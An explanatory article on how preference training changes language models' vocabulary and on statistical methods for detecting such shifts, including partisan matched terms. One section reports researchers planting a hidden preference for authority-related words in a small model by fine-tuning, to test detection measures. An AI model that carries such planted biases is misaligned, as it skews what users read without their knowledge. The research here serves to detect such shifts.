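# How preference training changes the words language models choose, and how to detect it

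## What is preference training, and what counts as a shift in word choice?

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which the model learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. Chatbot companies use it late in development to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. The judges compare whole answers, but a preference for certain answers can bring with it a preference for certain words. Researchers therefore study which words become more common after this training, and whether any of them convey an opinion of what they describe.

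### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into units called tokens. A common English word is usually one token, and a rarer word is usually several. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. After "The senator wants to repeal the", for example, it might give "estate" a probability of 4 per cent and "death" 2 per cent, and spread the remaining 94 per cent over thousands of alternatives. The program picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*).

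A shift in word choice is a change in these probabilities. If further training moves "estate" to 6 per cent and "death" to 1 per cent, "estate" goes from twice as likely as "death" to six times as likely, even though nobody has written a rule against "death".

Developers get the probabilities by training the model on enormous collections of text. At each step, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Xiao and Zhu list reported training totals of 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. This first phase produces a base model, which may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Its vocabulary depends heavily on the prompt. For example, if a prompt reads like a campaign leaflet, the model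 tends to continue with words typical of leaflets.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects instructions paired with example answers and continues training the model on them, counting only its errors on the answers. There may be tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, sometimes fewer, which is a tiny amount of data compared with the first phase. The model imitates the wording of the example answers, so people's word choices affect its vocabulary fairly directly at this stage.

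Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is useful because good answers are often hard to write but easy to recognise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. Xiao and Zhu illustrate it with a user who asks how to live a more environmentally friendly life. The model produces four answers, which annotators rank from best to worst: switch to an electric vehicle or a bicycle, buy from local farms, own fewer possessions, and go off-grid. Annotators rank the answers instead of scoring them because people find it hard to agree on what a score of seven out of ten would mean. From many such rankings, a second model, called the reward model, learns to give any answer a score meant to predict how much a judge would prefer it. The language model then generates new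 answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

No one marks individual words at any stage of preference training. The winning answer in the example ends with the phrase "protect our planet", but the annotators did not record whether that phrase helped it win or whether they chose it for the advice alone. The reward model also scores the answer as a whole. Any wording that tends to appear in high-scoring answers can therefore become more probable, by an amount that depends on the mathematics of the training.

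Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model on a fixed collection of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen earlier copy of the model as the reference. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute because the model does not generate new answers during training. This also means that DPO cannot test answers outside the collection, so those pairs are its only source of information about judges' preferences.

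In constitutional training, a model rather than a person judges harmfulness, using a short list of written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* (2022). In the first of its two stages, a model answers a prompt designed to draw out bad behaviour, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. In one example, a user asks for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the model first recommends an app. The model is then told to identify anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in that reply, and it rewrites the reply to describe the hacking as an invasion of privacy and advise against it. After several rounds, with principles drawn at random, the developers fine-tune a model on the final versions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, an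 AI judge picks the better one according to a principle, and a reward model learns from those picks. For helpfulness, the developers still used human judgements.

Bai and colleagues used about ten principles, where RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. They considered this more transparent because ten sentences are easy to read, while nobody can read and summarize that many labels. The gain is smaller than it appears for vocabulary, because a principle that tells a model to remove "toxic" content doesn't specify which words are toxic, so the model has to decide.

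Many developers add further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A tuned model is the result of all these steps, so a difference between it and its base model does not by itself show which step caused the difference.

### Style, tone and matched terms

Shifts in style words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "nuanced", matter much less than some other shifts in vocabulary. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) studied such words in scientific English. If a tuned model often writes that researchers "delve into" a data set rather than "examine" it, readers may tire of the prose, but the meaning is the same.

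Words of tone convey how certain or how friendly a writer is. They include hedges ("may", "it is possible that") and softeners ("I understand how disappointing this can be"). Developers can ask for them explicitly. Xiao and Zhu print a sample instruction for an AI judge of customer-service replies, which calls for courtesy, clarity and a positive tone. The winning reply apologises for a late parcel, while the losing one begins "Hey, stuff happens!" The replies differ in tone, but neither gives the parcel's location. Hedges, more than softeners, can change what a text asserts, because "the drug may cause headaches" is a weaker claim than "the drug causes headaches". A word count cannot establish whether the extra caution was justified.

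Matched terms are expressions for roughly the same thing that differ in connotation. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, give the example of a reporter who can call the left wing of the Democratic Party "progressives" or "radicals". Both words refer to the same people, which philosophers call sharing a denotation, but they invite different attitudes towards them. Webson and colleagues use an argument from the logician Gottlob Frege to show that this difference is part of meaning. The sentence "Undocumented workers are undocumented workers" is trivial. On their account, "Undocumented workers are illegal aliens" is true under exactly the same conditions, but it clearly means something different.

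Two pairs of terms from American politics make good test cases. Democrats tend to say "undocumented immigrant" and "estate tax", while Republicans tend to say "illegal immigrant" and "death tax". *How to Talk Like a Democrat (or a Republican)*, a summary of research on speeches in Congress from the business school Chicago Booth, lists "estate taxes" and "undocumented worker" as Democratic terms and "death taxes" and "illegal alien" as Republican ones. The research paper, *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2016), covers speeches from 1873 to 2016. It cites "death tax" and "estate tax" as well-known partisan phrases and lists "illegal immigration", reduced to its word stems, among the phrases most typical of Republicans in the 2007–08 session.

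These are tendencies, so a single use proves little. "Estate tax" is also the name in the federal tax code, so a tax lawyer of any party will write it. Most American news organisations had long used "illegal immigrant", the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Illegal immigrant’* in April 2013, by which time the term was openly disputed. Opponents argued that it was dehumanising and grouped people who had crossed a border with serious criminals. In October 2012 Poynter (2012), a journalism institute, published a defence of the phrase from the Associated Press, the news agency whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow. The agency argued that entering, living or working in the country without valid documents is illegal, and that "illegal" does not mean "criminal", since even parking can be illegal.

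The definition includes "roughly" because the paired terms are not exact synonyms. "Death tax" can also cover the inheritance taxes that some states charge heirs. The Miami Herald's style guide, which Poynter quoted, told reporters not to call a person an illegal immigrant because they would probably not know the person's specific legal status. On that reasoning, the two immigration terms differ in what a writer needs to know before using them, and the dispute over them is partly about accuracy.

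### Word choice, stance and topic

Stance is the side of a question that a text supports. People on opposing sides often use different words, but a sentence can support one side in the other side's vocabulary. "The government should deport undocumented immigrants without delay" supports strict enforcement but uses a term its opponents prefer. "Congress should offer illegal immigrants a path to citizenship" supports legalization but uses a term common among people who oppose it. Both sentences are ordinary English, and a reader who judged their stance by these terms would misclassify both.

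Members of Congress both speak and vote, so their records allow a rough check on how closely word choice matches political stance. Gentzkow and colleagues compared a measure of how Republican each member's language was with a standard measure of ideology computed from votes. The correlation was 0.537 over all sessions, but only 0.129 after they accounted for party. Within a party, wording is therefore a weak guide to how a member votes. Votes are an imperfect measure of stance, since members sometimes vote tactically, but these results are a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's opinions from its vocabulary.

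A change in topic can also be mistaken for a change in word choice. A text about gun violence and a text about budgets will use very different words, even if neither writer chose between synonyms. Suppose a tuned model uses the phrase "gun violence" twice as often as its base model. If it also brings up shootings twice as often, it has changed the subject and kept its terminology. Gentzkow and colleagues dealt with this by sorting phrases into 22 topics. They then estimated separately how well an observer could guess a speaker's party from the topic alone, such as taxes or the environment, and from the phrases used within a topic, such as "tax relief" or "tax breaks" in a speech on taxes.

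Word choice cannot always be separated from content. After a gunman killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, Democrats called the event a "mass shooting" and Republicans called it "radical Islamic terrorism". Both phrases referred to the same event, but the first leads to discussion of gun control and the second to national security and immigration, so a writer's choice between them partly determines the topic that follows.

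### Approved by whom, and compared with what

Some matched terms have official backing and can be called "sanctioned vocabulary", meaning approved vocabulary. The label is meaningful only if the authority is named, because authorities disagree and change their rules. In October 2012 the Associated Press (AP) stood by "illegal immigrant", while the Miami Herald's guide preferred "undocumented immigrant". Six months later Kathleen Carroll, a senior vice president at the AP, wrote that its stylebook "no longer sanctions" the phrase "illegal immigrant", in a statement that the Latin Times quoted. The new entry, which the AP published in its own announcement, allowed "illegal" for actions but not for people. It also ruled out "undocumented", except in direct quotations, so the AP no longer approved either term. Writers were instead to describe how a person had come to be in the country, for instance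 by "entering a country illegally".

So calling a term sanctioned requires a date as well as a named authority, especially since approved terms can pick up the stigma of what they describe and be replaced. A sanctioned term need not be the gentler one or the one the left prefers. In 2006, Frank Luntz, a Republican consultant, circulated a memorandum advising the party's congressional candidates on wording for taxes, trade and other subjects. Such a lexicon is also an authority for the people who follow it. An AI developer's written rules would be another if they recommended particular words.

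A shift in word choice has to be measured against a stated baseline, usually the base model, an earlier version of the same product, or human writing. If a word appears once per million words in a base model's output, but five times per million in both the tuned model's output and comparable human prose, then its use has grown fivefold from the base model but is normal by human standards. Juzek and Ward, who compared a tuned Llama model with its base version, point out that such a comparison does not necessarily identify words the tuned model overuses relative to people, and they ran a separate check against scientific abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. A comparison with an earlier release shows only what changed between two models that had both already been through preference training.

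The contexts have to match as well. A model that answers chemistry questions will use the word "intricate" more often than one that writes recipes, whatever its training. "Human writers" is also too loose a standard for disputed terms. In 2012, a tuned model that always wrote "undocumented immigrant" would have matched the Miami Herald's recommended usage but not the Associated Press's in the same month.

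## How can a subtle shift in word choice be detected?

The usual method is to have a base model and its tuned version write on the same subjects, then compare how often each uses every word. Researchers collect and clean the text, label the parts of speech, and count the words. After comparing the counts as rates, they correct for the large number of comparisons and check some of the results by hand. An error at any step can hide an effect of training or create a spurious one.

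Juzek and Ward applied the method to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta with about three billion parameters. They sampled 10,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, dropped those shorter than 40 words, and split each of the remaining 9,853 in half. The base and tuned versions of the model each received the first half of every abstract and wrote a continuation. This kept the topic the same for both versions and let the researchers compare the continuations with the human-written second halves.

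### Getting comparable text from both models

Base models do not follow instructions, so asking both models the same question rarely works. A base model given the line "Write a paragraph about immigration policy" may continue it with "in no more than 300 words", as if the line came from a worksheet.

Researchers can get around this by giving the base model a text to continue, or by putting several example questions and answers before the new question, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. The examples can skew the results of a vocabulary study, because models tend to reuse words from the prompt. An example answer containing "undocumented immigrants" makes that term more likely in the next answer. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving both models the same examples, keeping the terms under study out of them, and repeating the test with different examples.

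Continuation has a similar problem. Juzek and Ward gave both models the same short instruction, to continue the academic article, before every half abstract. For the base model, the instruction was just more text to continue, but the tuned model had learned to treat such a sentence as a command. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, studied six model families and gave the base models only the half abstract. The tuned models also received a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text, telling them to reply with only the continuation. This suits each model better, but the inputs now differ, and the message itself might make the prose more formal. Running the tuned model again on the half abstract alone would test for this. If a word stays equally common without the message, the message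 does not explain its frequency.

The choice of source text can also skew the comparison. Abstracts from before 2022 contain no chatbot prose, but the models' training data very probably includes some of them. A base model that has memorized an abstract may reproduce its real ending and so seem closer to human usage than it is.

The settings for generating text also affect the results. Juzek and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which makes the results repeatable but can exaggerate a small preference. If a model gives "undocumented" a probability of 51 per cent and "illegal" 49 per cent, this setting produces "undocumented" every time. To prevent loops, they also stopped the models from repeating any sequence of four tokens. In a study of official terminology, that rule could force a model to reword a term of four or more tokens on its second use.

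### Cleaning, tagging and counting

Raw output contains remarks such as "Certainly, here is the continuation", along with sentences repeated in a loop. If the remarks were left in, "certainly" would look unusually common in scientific prose. Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the commentary. Their prompt did not forbid rewording, which is a weakness because GPT-4o is also a tuned model and may overuse some words itself.

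Juzek and colleagues told their cleaning model only to delete words, and they cleaned the human text the same way as the models' text. A companion paper, *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), still lists subtle artefacts from this step among its limitations. A simple program can check for rewording by confirming that every remaining word appears in the original, in the same order.

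Next, tagging software labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and reduces it to its dictionary form, or lemma. "Delves" and "delved" then both count as "delve", while the noun "run" stays separate from the verb. Taggers make mistakes, some of which appear in Juzek and Ward's results. The two largest increases are for the adjective "nuanced" and a verb, "nuance", in that order. Scientists seldom use "nuance" as a verb, so the second entry is almost certainly "nuanced" mistaken for a past participle. The list also includes a verb "multifacete", which the software must have derived from "multifaceted". An automatic ranking treats such entries as separate words, but a person reading the list can merge them.

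The counts then become rates. If a word $w$ occurs $y_w$ times in a corpus of $n$ words, its rate per million is

$$r_w = \frac{y_w}{n} \times 10^6.$$

With $B$ for the base model and $T$ for the tuned model, the percentage change is

$$\frac{r_w^{T} - r_w^{B}}{r_w^{B}} \times 100.$$

Percentages are easy to read, but they become erratic when the base rate is close to zero.

### Size of a difference and strength of evidence

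A chi-square test estimates whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. It uses a table with four cells: occurrences of the word and of all other words, in each of the two corpora. For each cell, the researcher works out the count $E$ to expect if both models used the word at the same rate, and compares it with the observed count $O$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}.$$

If the models do not differ, chi-square exceeds 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time. Chi-square measures the strength of the evidence for a difference but is a poor guide to its size. With enough text, even a trivial difference in the use of "the" will give a value above 3.84.

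Ranking words by the size of the change can put uninformative words at the top. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared several measures on speeches about abortion in the United States Senate in 1999 and 2000. Subtracting each word's proportion in one party's speeches from its proportion in the other's put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" near the top of the Republican one, because the proportions of common words fluctuate most. Ratios favored rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby", a more informative word. Any word that only one party used had an infinite ratio. Deleting common words in advance is a poor solution because a standard list of words to ignore would remove "her", which is relevant to abortion.

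Monroe and his co-authors recommended the log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior. In practice, the prior is a set of imaginary word counts, which the researcher adds to both corpora before comparing them. With $\alpha_w$ for the imaginary count of word $w$, and $\alpha_0$ for the total over all words, the measure is

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w^{T}+\alpha_w}{n^{T}+\alpha_0-y_w^{T}-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y_w^{B}+\alpha_w}{n^{B}+\alpha_0-y_w^{B}-\alpha_w}.$$

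Logarithms here are natural ones. Zero means no difference, and a positive value means that the tuned model uses the word more. Raising $e$ to the power $\delta_w$ turns the result back into a ratio. The uncertainty depends mainly on the smaller of the two counts:

$$\sigma_w^2 \approx \frac{1}{y_w^{T}+\alpha_w} + \frac{1}{y_w^{B}+\alpha_w}, \qquad z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sigma_w}.$$

Ranking words by $z_w$ puts large, well-supported differences first. The simplest prior adds the same small number, such as 0.5, to every word's count. An informative prior adds imaginary counts in proportion to each word's frequency in a broader body of text, which pulls the estimated differences towards zero. In the Senate speeches, the informative prior removed "the", "of" and "be" from the top Republican words and brought in "infant" and "brutal". *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*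 (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the method's z-scores to pick out distinctive words in online posts.

### Recalculating the figure for "nuanced"

Juzek and Ward report that "nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million in the base model's text and 51.4 times per million in the tuned model's, an increase of 8,342.8 per cent. The number of occurrences can be worked out from the rates. The base model's rates for the leading words include 0.6, 1.2, 2.4, 4.3 and 6.1, which are all multiples of about 0.61, allowing for rounding. One occurrence therefore adds about 0.61 per million, so the base model used "nuanced" once. The same reasoning gives 91 occurrences for the tuned model.

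These counts also match the published percentages for other words if the corpora contained about 1.64 million and 1.77 million tokens. Juzek and Ward give larger totals, 2.3 million and 2.2 million words, but the difference matters little here because almost all the uncertainty comes from the single occurrence in the base model's text.

The headline figure depends on one or two words in more than a million. If the base model had written "nuanced" twice, the increase would have been about 4,100 per cent. With three occurrences it would have been about 2,700 per cent, and with none it could not have been calculated.

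The difference itself is real. If both models had used the word at the same rate, the 92 occurrences would have split roughly 44 to 48, and the chance of a split as uneven as 1 to 91 is negligible. Adding 0.5 to each count gives a log-odds ratio of

$$\delta \approx \log\frac{91.5}{1.5} + \log\frac{1.64}{1.77} \approx 4.11 - 0.08 = 4.03,$$

with a standard error of

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{91.5}+\frac{1}{1.5}} \approx 0.82.$$

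The tuned model used the word about 57 times as often, with a 95 per cent interval from about 11 to 280 times. The formula for this interval is rough when a count is this small, and an exact calculation gives about 15 to 3,400 times. Both intervals support a rise of more than tenfold, but they are too wide to distinguish a thirtyfold rise from a two-hundredfold one.

The estimate also depends on the prior. A prior equivalent to 100,000 words, with "nuanced" at its average rate in the two corpora, adds 2.7 to each count instead of 0.5, which lowers the estimated ratio from 57 to about 24. Anyone who publishes a smoothed ratio for a rare word should therefore state the prior.

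The same calculation for three other words from Juzek and Ward's list, with counts inferred in the same way, shows how poorly percentages rank the evidence:

| Word | Base count | Tuned count | Percentage change | Chi-square | Log-odds ratio (0.5 added) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 1 | 91 | +8,343% | 81 | 4.03 | 4.9 |
| underscore (verb) | 7 | 221 | +2,829% | 185 | 3.31 | 8.9 |
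| radar (noun) | 1 | 29 | +2,591% | 24 | 2.90 | 3.5 |
| secondly (adverb) | 10 | 183 | +1,598% | 142 | 2.78 | 8.8 |

The percentage increase for "secondly" is less than a fifth of that for "nuanced", but the evidence for the increase is much stronger because the base model used "secondly" ten times.

### Many tests, and words that cluster

A researcher who tests 20,000 words at the 5 per cent level should expect about 1,000 false alarms even if the models are identical. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which here raises the chi-square threshold from 3.84 to about 22. A milder alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the words that pass. It suits an exploratory list, where a few errors are tolerable. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the base model, but they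 do not report a correction. "Nuanced" and "underscore" would easily pass either correction, but some of the weaker entries might not.

"Radar" would survive the Bonferroni correction but is almost certainly an artefact. Several abstracts in the sample were about radar, and the tuned model used the word in its continuations of them while the base model did not. A chi-square test treats all 29 occurrences as independent, although a text that mentions radar once will probably mention it again. Correcting for many tests does not fix this, because the correction assumes that each p-value is valid.

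The remedy is to resample whole documents, a form of the bootstrap. A program draws 9,853 abstracts at random from the original 9,853, allowing repeats, and takes both models' continuations of each abstract drawn. It recalculates the log-odds ratio, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Suppose all 29 uses of "radar" came from three abstracts. About 5 per cent of the samples would miss all three and show no rise in the word. If the 91 uses of "nuanced" came from 80 abstracts, the tuned model's rate would barely change between samples. The base model's single use would still be missing from about 37 per cent of them, leaving a count of zero, so the calculation also needs smoothing.

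Juzek and colleagues deal with clustering by counting documents instead of words. From each continuation they take a window of 50 tokens, at the same relative position in the human, base and tuned versions, and record only whether the word appears there. If a word appears in $c$ of $R$ windows, its smoothed prevalence is

$$\ell = \frac{c + \tfrac{1}{2}}{R+1}.$$

Twenty uses of "radar" in one abstract then count once at most. To look for words that became common after the base stage, they combine the three prevalences, with $H$ for human text, in what they call the Triangulated Preference Shift:

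$$\text{TPS} = \min(\ell_T - \ell_H,\ \ell_T - \ell_B) - \max(0,\ \ell_B - \ell_H).$$

In their example, a word appears in 10 per cent of human windows, 12 per cent of base windows and 20 per cent of tuned windows. The tuned model exceeds the base model by 8 points, and the formula subtracts the 2 points by which the base model exceeds human usage, leaving a score of 0.06. This subtraction is deliberately strict, so the score misses some real shifts. If a base model underuses a word and tuning brings it up to the human level, the score is zero even though the model's vocabulary has changed.

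The score is also poor at detecting changes in rare words. A word that occurs 51 times per million, as "nuanced" does in the Llama study, can appear in at most about 0.26 per cent of 50-token windows, so it could score no more than 0.0026. By comparison, "furthermore" scores 0.075 across the six families. The score therefore works well for everyday academic prose but poorly for an uncommon political term, for which Juzek and colleagues suggest ratios might work better.

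Despite its name, the score also cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions), as Ming and colleagues acknowledge. Separating them requires copies of the model saved between the two stages.

### Measuring probabilities directly

Detecting a small change by counting words takes many samples. In the example from the previous section, "estate" rose from 4 to 6 per cent after "The senator wants to repeal the". A researcher would need about 1,900 completions from each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5 per cent level. A researcher with access to the models' probabilities needs only one run of each model. For a fair comparison, the researcher should score the full phrases "estate tax" and "death tax", since a word other than "tax" might follow "estate".

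Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to a finished text. Florida State University's *Why Does ChatGPT ‘Delve’ So Much?*, a news article about Juzek and Ward's research, describes a test that compared a base and a tuned Llama model on abstracts containing words such as "delve". The tuned model had lower perplexity, which means it assigned the abstracts higher probability. Perplexity averages over every word in a passage, so some of the gap could come from the rest of the prose. Scoring two versions of a sentence that differ in a single term would remove that doubt.

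For an individual token, the natural measure is the log ratio, $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ is its probability under the first model and $q$ its probability under the second. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, explain how it relates to RLHF. In the standard theory, training with a reward $r$ multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the training, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

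$$\log q - \log p = \beta r + \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The log ratio therefore ranks answers exactly as the reward would, which is why researchers call it an implicit reward. The calculation works for almost any two models, whether or not anyone trained one of them from the other. A high implicit reward for a word therefore doesn't show that human judges liked it.

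The raw log ratio fails on rare tokens. Suppose a meaningless fragment rises from one chance in a trillion to one in a hundred million. Its log ratio is 9.2, while the ratio for "estate", rising from 4 to 6 per cent, is only 0.41. The fragment would rank far above "estate" even though neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues solve this by weighting the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

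$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

The initials stand for mixture-weighted log ratio. "Estate" now scores 0.02, and the fragment scores less than 0.0000001. "Death", which fell from 2 to 1 per cent in the same example, scores −0.01.

To find out which measure works best, Christian and colleagues made a known change to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They fine-tuned it on 360 pairs of prompts and answers, teaching it to answer prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with one of ten words associated with authority: respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. On nine similar prompts kept out of training, the altered model always replied with one of these words. They then compared it with the original model using eight measures, and counted how many of the ten words ranked in each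 measure's top ten.

The raw log ratio failed to recover all ten. Four measures succeeded when the test prompts had the same chat formatting as the training prompts: the mixture-weighted ratio, a log ratio weighted by the second model's probability alone, a log ratio with a floor under very small probabilities, and a measure based on a standard distance between distributions. Without the matching format, the two probability-weighted ratios tied for best. Christian and colleagues preferred the mixture-weighted version because swapping the two models changes only its sign, which reverses the ranking. In their main text, they overstate its performance by describing it as better than every other measure.

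This test was easy in some respects, because the planted change was so strong that the altered model gave no other answers, and every answer was a single word. A preference that moves a term from 4 to 6 per cent within a paragraph would be much harder to find. The effect of formatting is still a warning, because the prompt format prevented some of the measures from detecting the planted preference even though it was just as present in the model.

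### Counting matched terms

For matched terms, the useful quantity is usually a term's share within its pair:

$$s = \frac{\text{uses of term A}}{\text{uses of term A} + \text{uses of term B}}.$$

A term's total frequency depends on both how often the topic comes up and which term the writer chooses for it. Monroe and colleagues counted news items from 1999 and 2000 that contained a form of "tax" together with either "estate" or "death". National Public Radio and Fox News had almost the same number of "estate" items, 172 and 167, but National Public Radio had 209 "death" items and Fox had 450. "Estate" items therefore made up 45 per cent of the combined count at National Public Radio and 27 per cent at Fox.

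Monroe and colleagues call their count a toy example. It would assign an item about a murder and a tax bill to "death", and one about property prices and taxes to "estate". The "estate" share was 62 per cent for the New York Times and 59 per cent for the conservative Washington Times, far higher than for either broadcaster, perhaps because newspapers carry so much property news. Counting the full phrases "estate tax" and "death tax" would remove most of these errors. A person should still read a sample to confirm that the writer could have used either term and was not quoting someone else.

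The prompt must avoid both terms, or the model may copy the one it was given. Counting only two terms can also miss the model's main choice. For example, a model that followed the Associated Press's 2013 rule would use neither "illegal immigrant" nor "undocumented immigrant". It is better to count every common alternative, including descriptions such as "people who entered the country illegally", and to report how often the model avoided the subject. Both models should also argue for the same position, because a model may change its terms when it changes sides, whatever its usual preference.

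### When no base model is public

For many commercial chatbots, researchers have no base model to test. Juzek and colleagues left out ChatGPT because no base version of its models has been public since GPT-4. They add that, since GPT-5, users can no longer set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Repeated runs therefore give different answers, so researchers have to collect many and report the variation.

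Human writing on the same prompts can substitute for the base model. Juzek and colleagues subtract a word's prevalence in the human continuations from its prevalence in the model's, so a word with a prevalence of 18 per cent in the model's continuations and 10 per cent in the human ones scores 0.08. This can show that a chatbot overuses a word relative to a particular group of writers, but the base model may have overused it already.

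Researchers can also look for shifts in published text, which requires no access to any model. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, identified 21 words that had become much more common in scientific abstracts. Attributing the increase to chatbots is an assumption, though, because word choice in scientific writing also changes without them.

A researcher can also compare two tuned models with each other. Christian and colleagues used the mixture-weighted ratio to compare tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, which they asked to name the greatest thing ever in one word. "Freedom" was the answer most characteristic of Llama, and "Love" was the word most characteristic of Gemma. A person had to interpret the rankings, because Llama's next few entries included "Un", "Cur" and "Har", which are probably the first pieces of longer words, and Gemma's most characteristic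 token was a formatting mark for bold type. Models from different companies split words into different tokens, so the comparison covers only the tokens they share. This comparison can show that two models favour different words, but not which of them moved away from its base model or at what stage of training.

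## What do comparisons of base and tuned models show?

Some words are many times more common in a tuned model's writing than in its base model's. Researchers have found this in scientific prose and in one-word answers, but they are less certain of the cause. Many credit preference training, but models with public checkpoints from every stage of training also show large shifts at supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tuning sometimes makes a stylistic habit less common.

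### Words that rise in scientific prose

In their first study, from 2024, Juzek and Ward asked why ChatGPT writes "delve" so often. In PubMed abstracts, "delves" had risen from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. They compared abstracts by ChatGPT with the kinds of text that models learn from, namely Wikipedia, news text and online preprints. "Delve" and the other words they studied were far rarer in those texts, so simple imitation of the training data seemed unlikely. Commentators had suggested that the words came from the English of the people who rate chatbot answers, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of regional varieties of English, although it held only about a million words for most varieties.

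A test on Meta's Llama 2 pointed to the later stages of training as the source of the shift in word choice. Juzek and Ward measured how predictable 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to the base and tuned versions, with lower scores meaning more predictable. The base model's scores were almost the same, 1.616 for the human abstracts and 1.633 for ChatGPT's. The tuned model's were 1.051 and 0.886, so ChatGPT's prose was clearly more predictable to it. Like perplexity, though, these scores cover whole passages, so the words tuned models favour may not explain the gap.

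In 2025 Juzek and Ward counted words directly in the comparison of Llama 3.2 3B continuations described above. Apart from "nuanced" and "underscore", the largest well-supported increases include "firstly", from 2.4 to 119.2 occurrences per million words, and "generalizability", from 2.4 to 78.5. Other entries in their table are subject words, such as "theanine", a compound found in tea. Fourteen of the 19 entries appear only once in the base model's text, so their exact order is not very informative. The more reliable entries are words that put points in order or comment on what a study can show. None of the 19 is a politically contested term.

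Juzek and Ward found that, of the 814 words that had risen significantly, the tuned model used 813 significantly more than the scientists who wrote the original abstracts, so it had moved away from human usage. They also collected 32 entries that earlier research had described as overused by chatbots, and found 28 of them on their list of words that had risen. The 32 entries are forms of only 25 words, since "delve" alone appears in four forms. Even so, 28 is more than the 16 or so matches expected if a random half of all words had risen.

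Neither check identifies the training stage responsible, because the tuned Llama had gone through SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) and safety training. Juzek and Ward considered preference training the most plausible cause because they knew of no evidence that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, leads to overused words. But that lack of evidence doesn't rule out SFT, which could easily have this effect when other chatbots write the example answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources of such examples for OLMo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. A model trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers can pick up ChatGPT's vocabulary before preference training begins.

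### Do raters prefer these words?

If preference training made the words common, the people who judge answers should tend to choose texts that contain them. Juzek and Ward tested this twice.

In their first experiment, Juzek and Ward showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts for the same paper. ChatGPT had written one version with at least three of the overused words and the other with none. The 607 usable ratings leaned slightly against the overused words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). When an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, raters preferred the alternative about 58 per cent of the time, but they had no clear preference in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspected that some raters already associated "delve" with chatbots. They also thought that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words had made the abstracts worse.

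The second experiment avoided forcing. GPT-4o reduced each of 50 published abstracts to keywords, and the tuned Llama wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. Juzek and Ward discarded those of the wrong length and those with any of 21 notorious words such as "delve" and "realm", which left 8,710. To score each abstract, they took the words in it that had become more frequent in their Llama comparison, added up the percentage increases, and divided the total by 1,000. They paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts from each set of keywords and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. The high-scoring abstracts had an average score of 7.2 and an average length of 105 words, compared with 1.7 and 104 words for the low-scoring ones.

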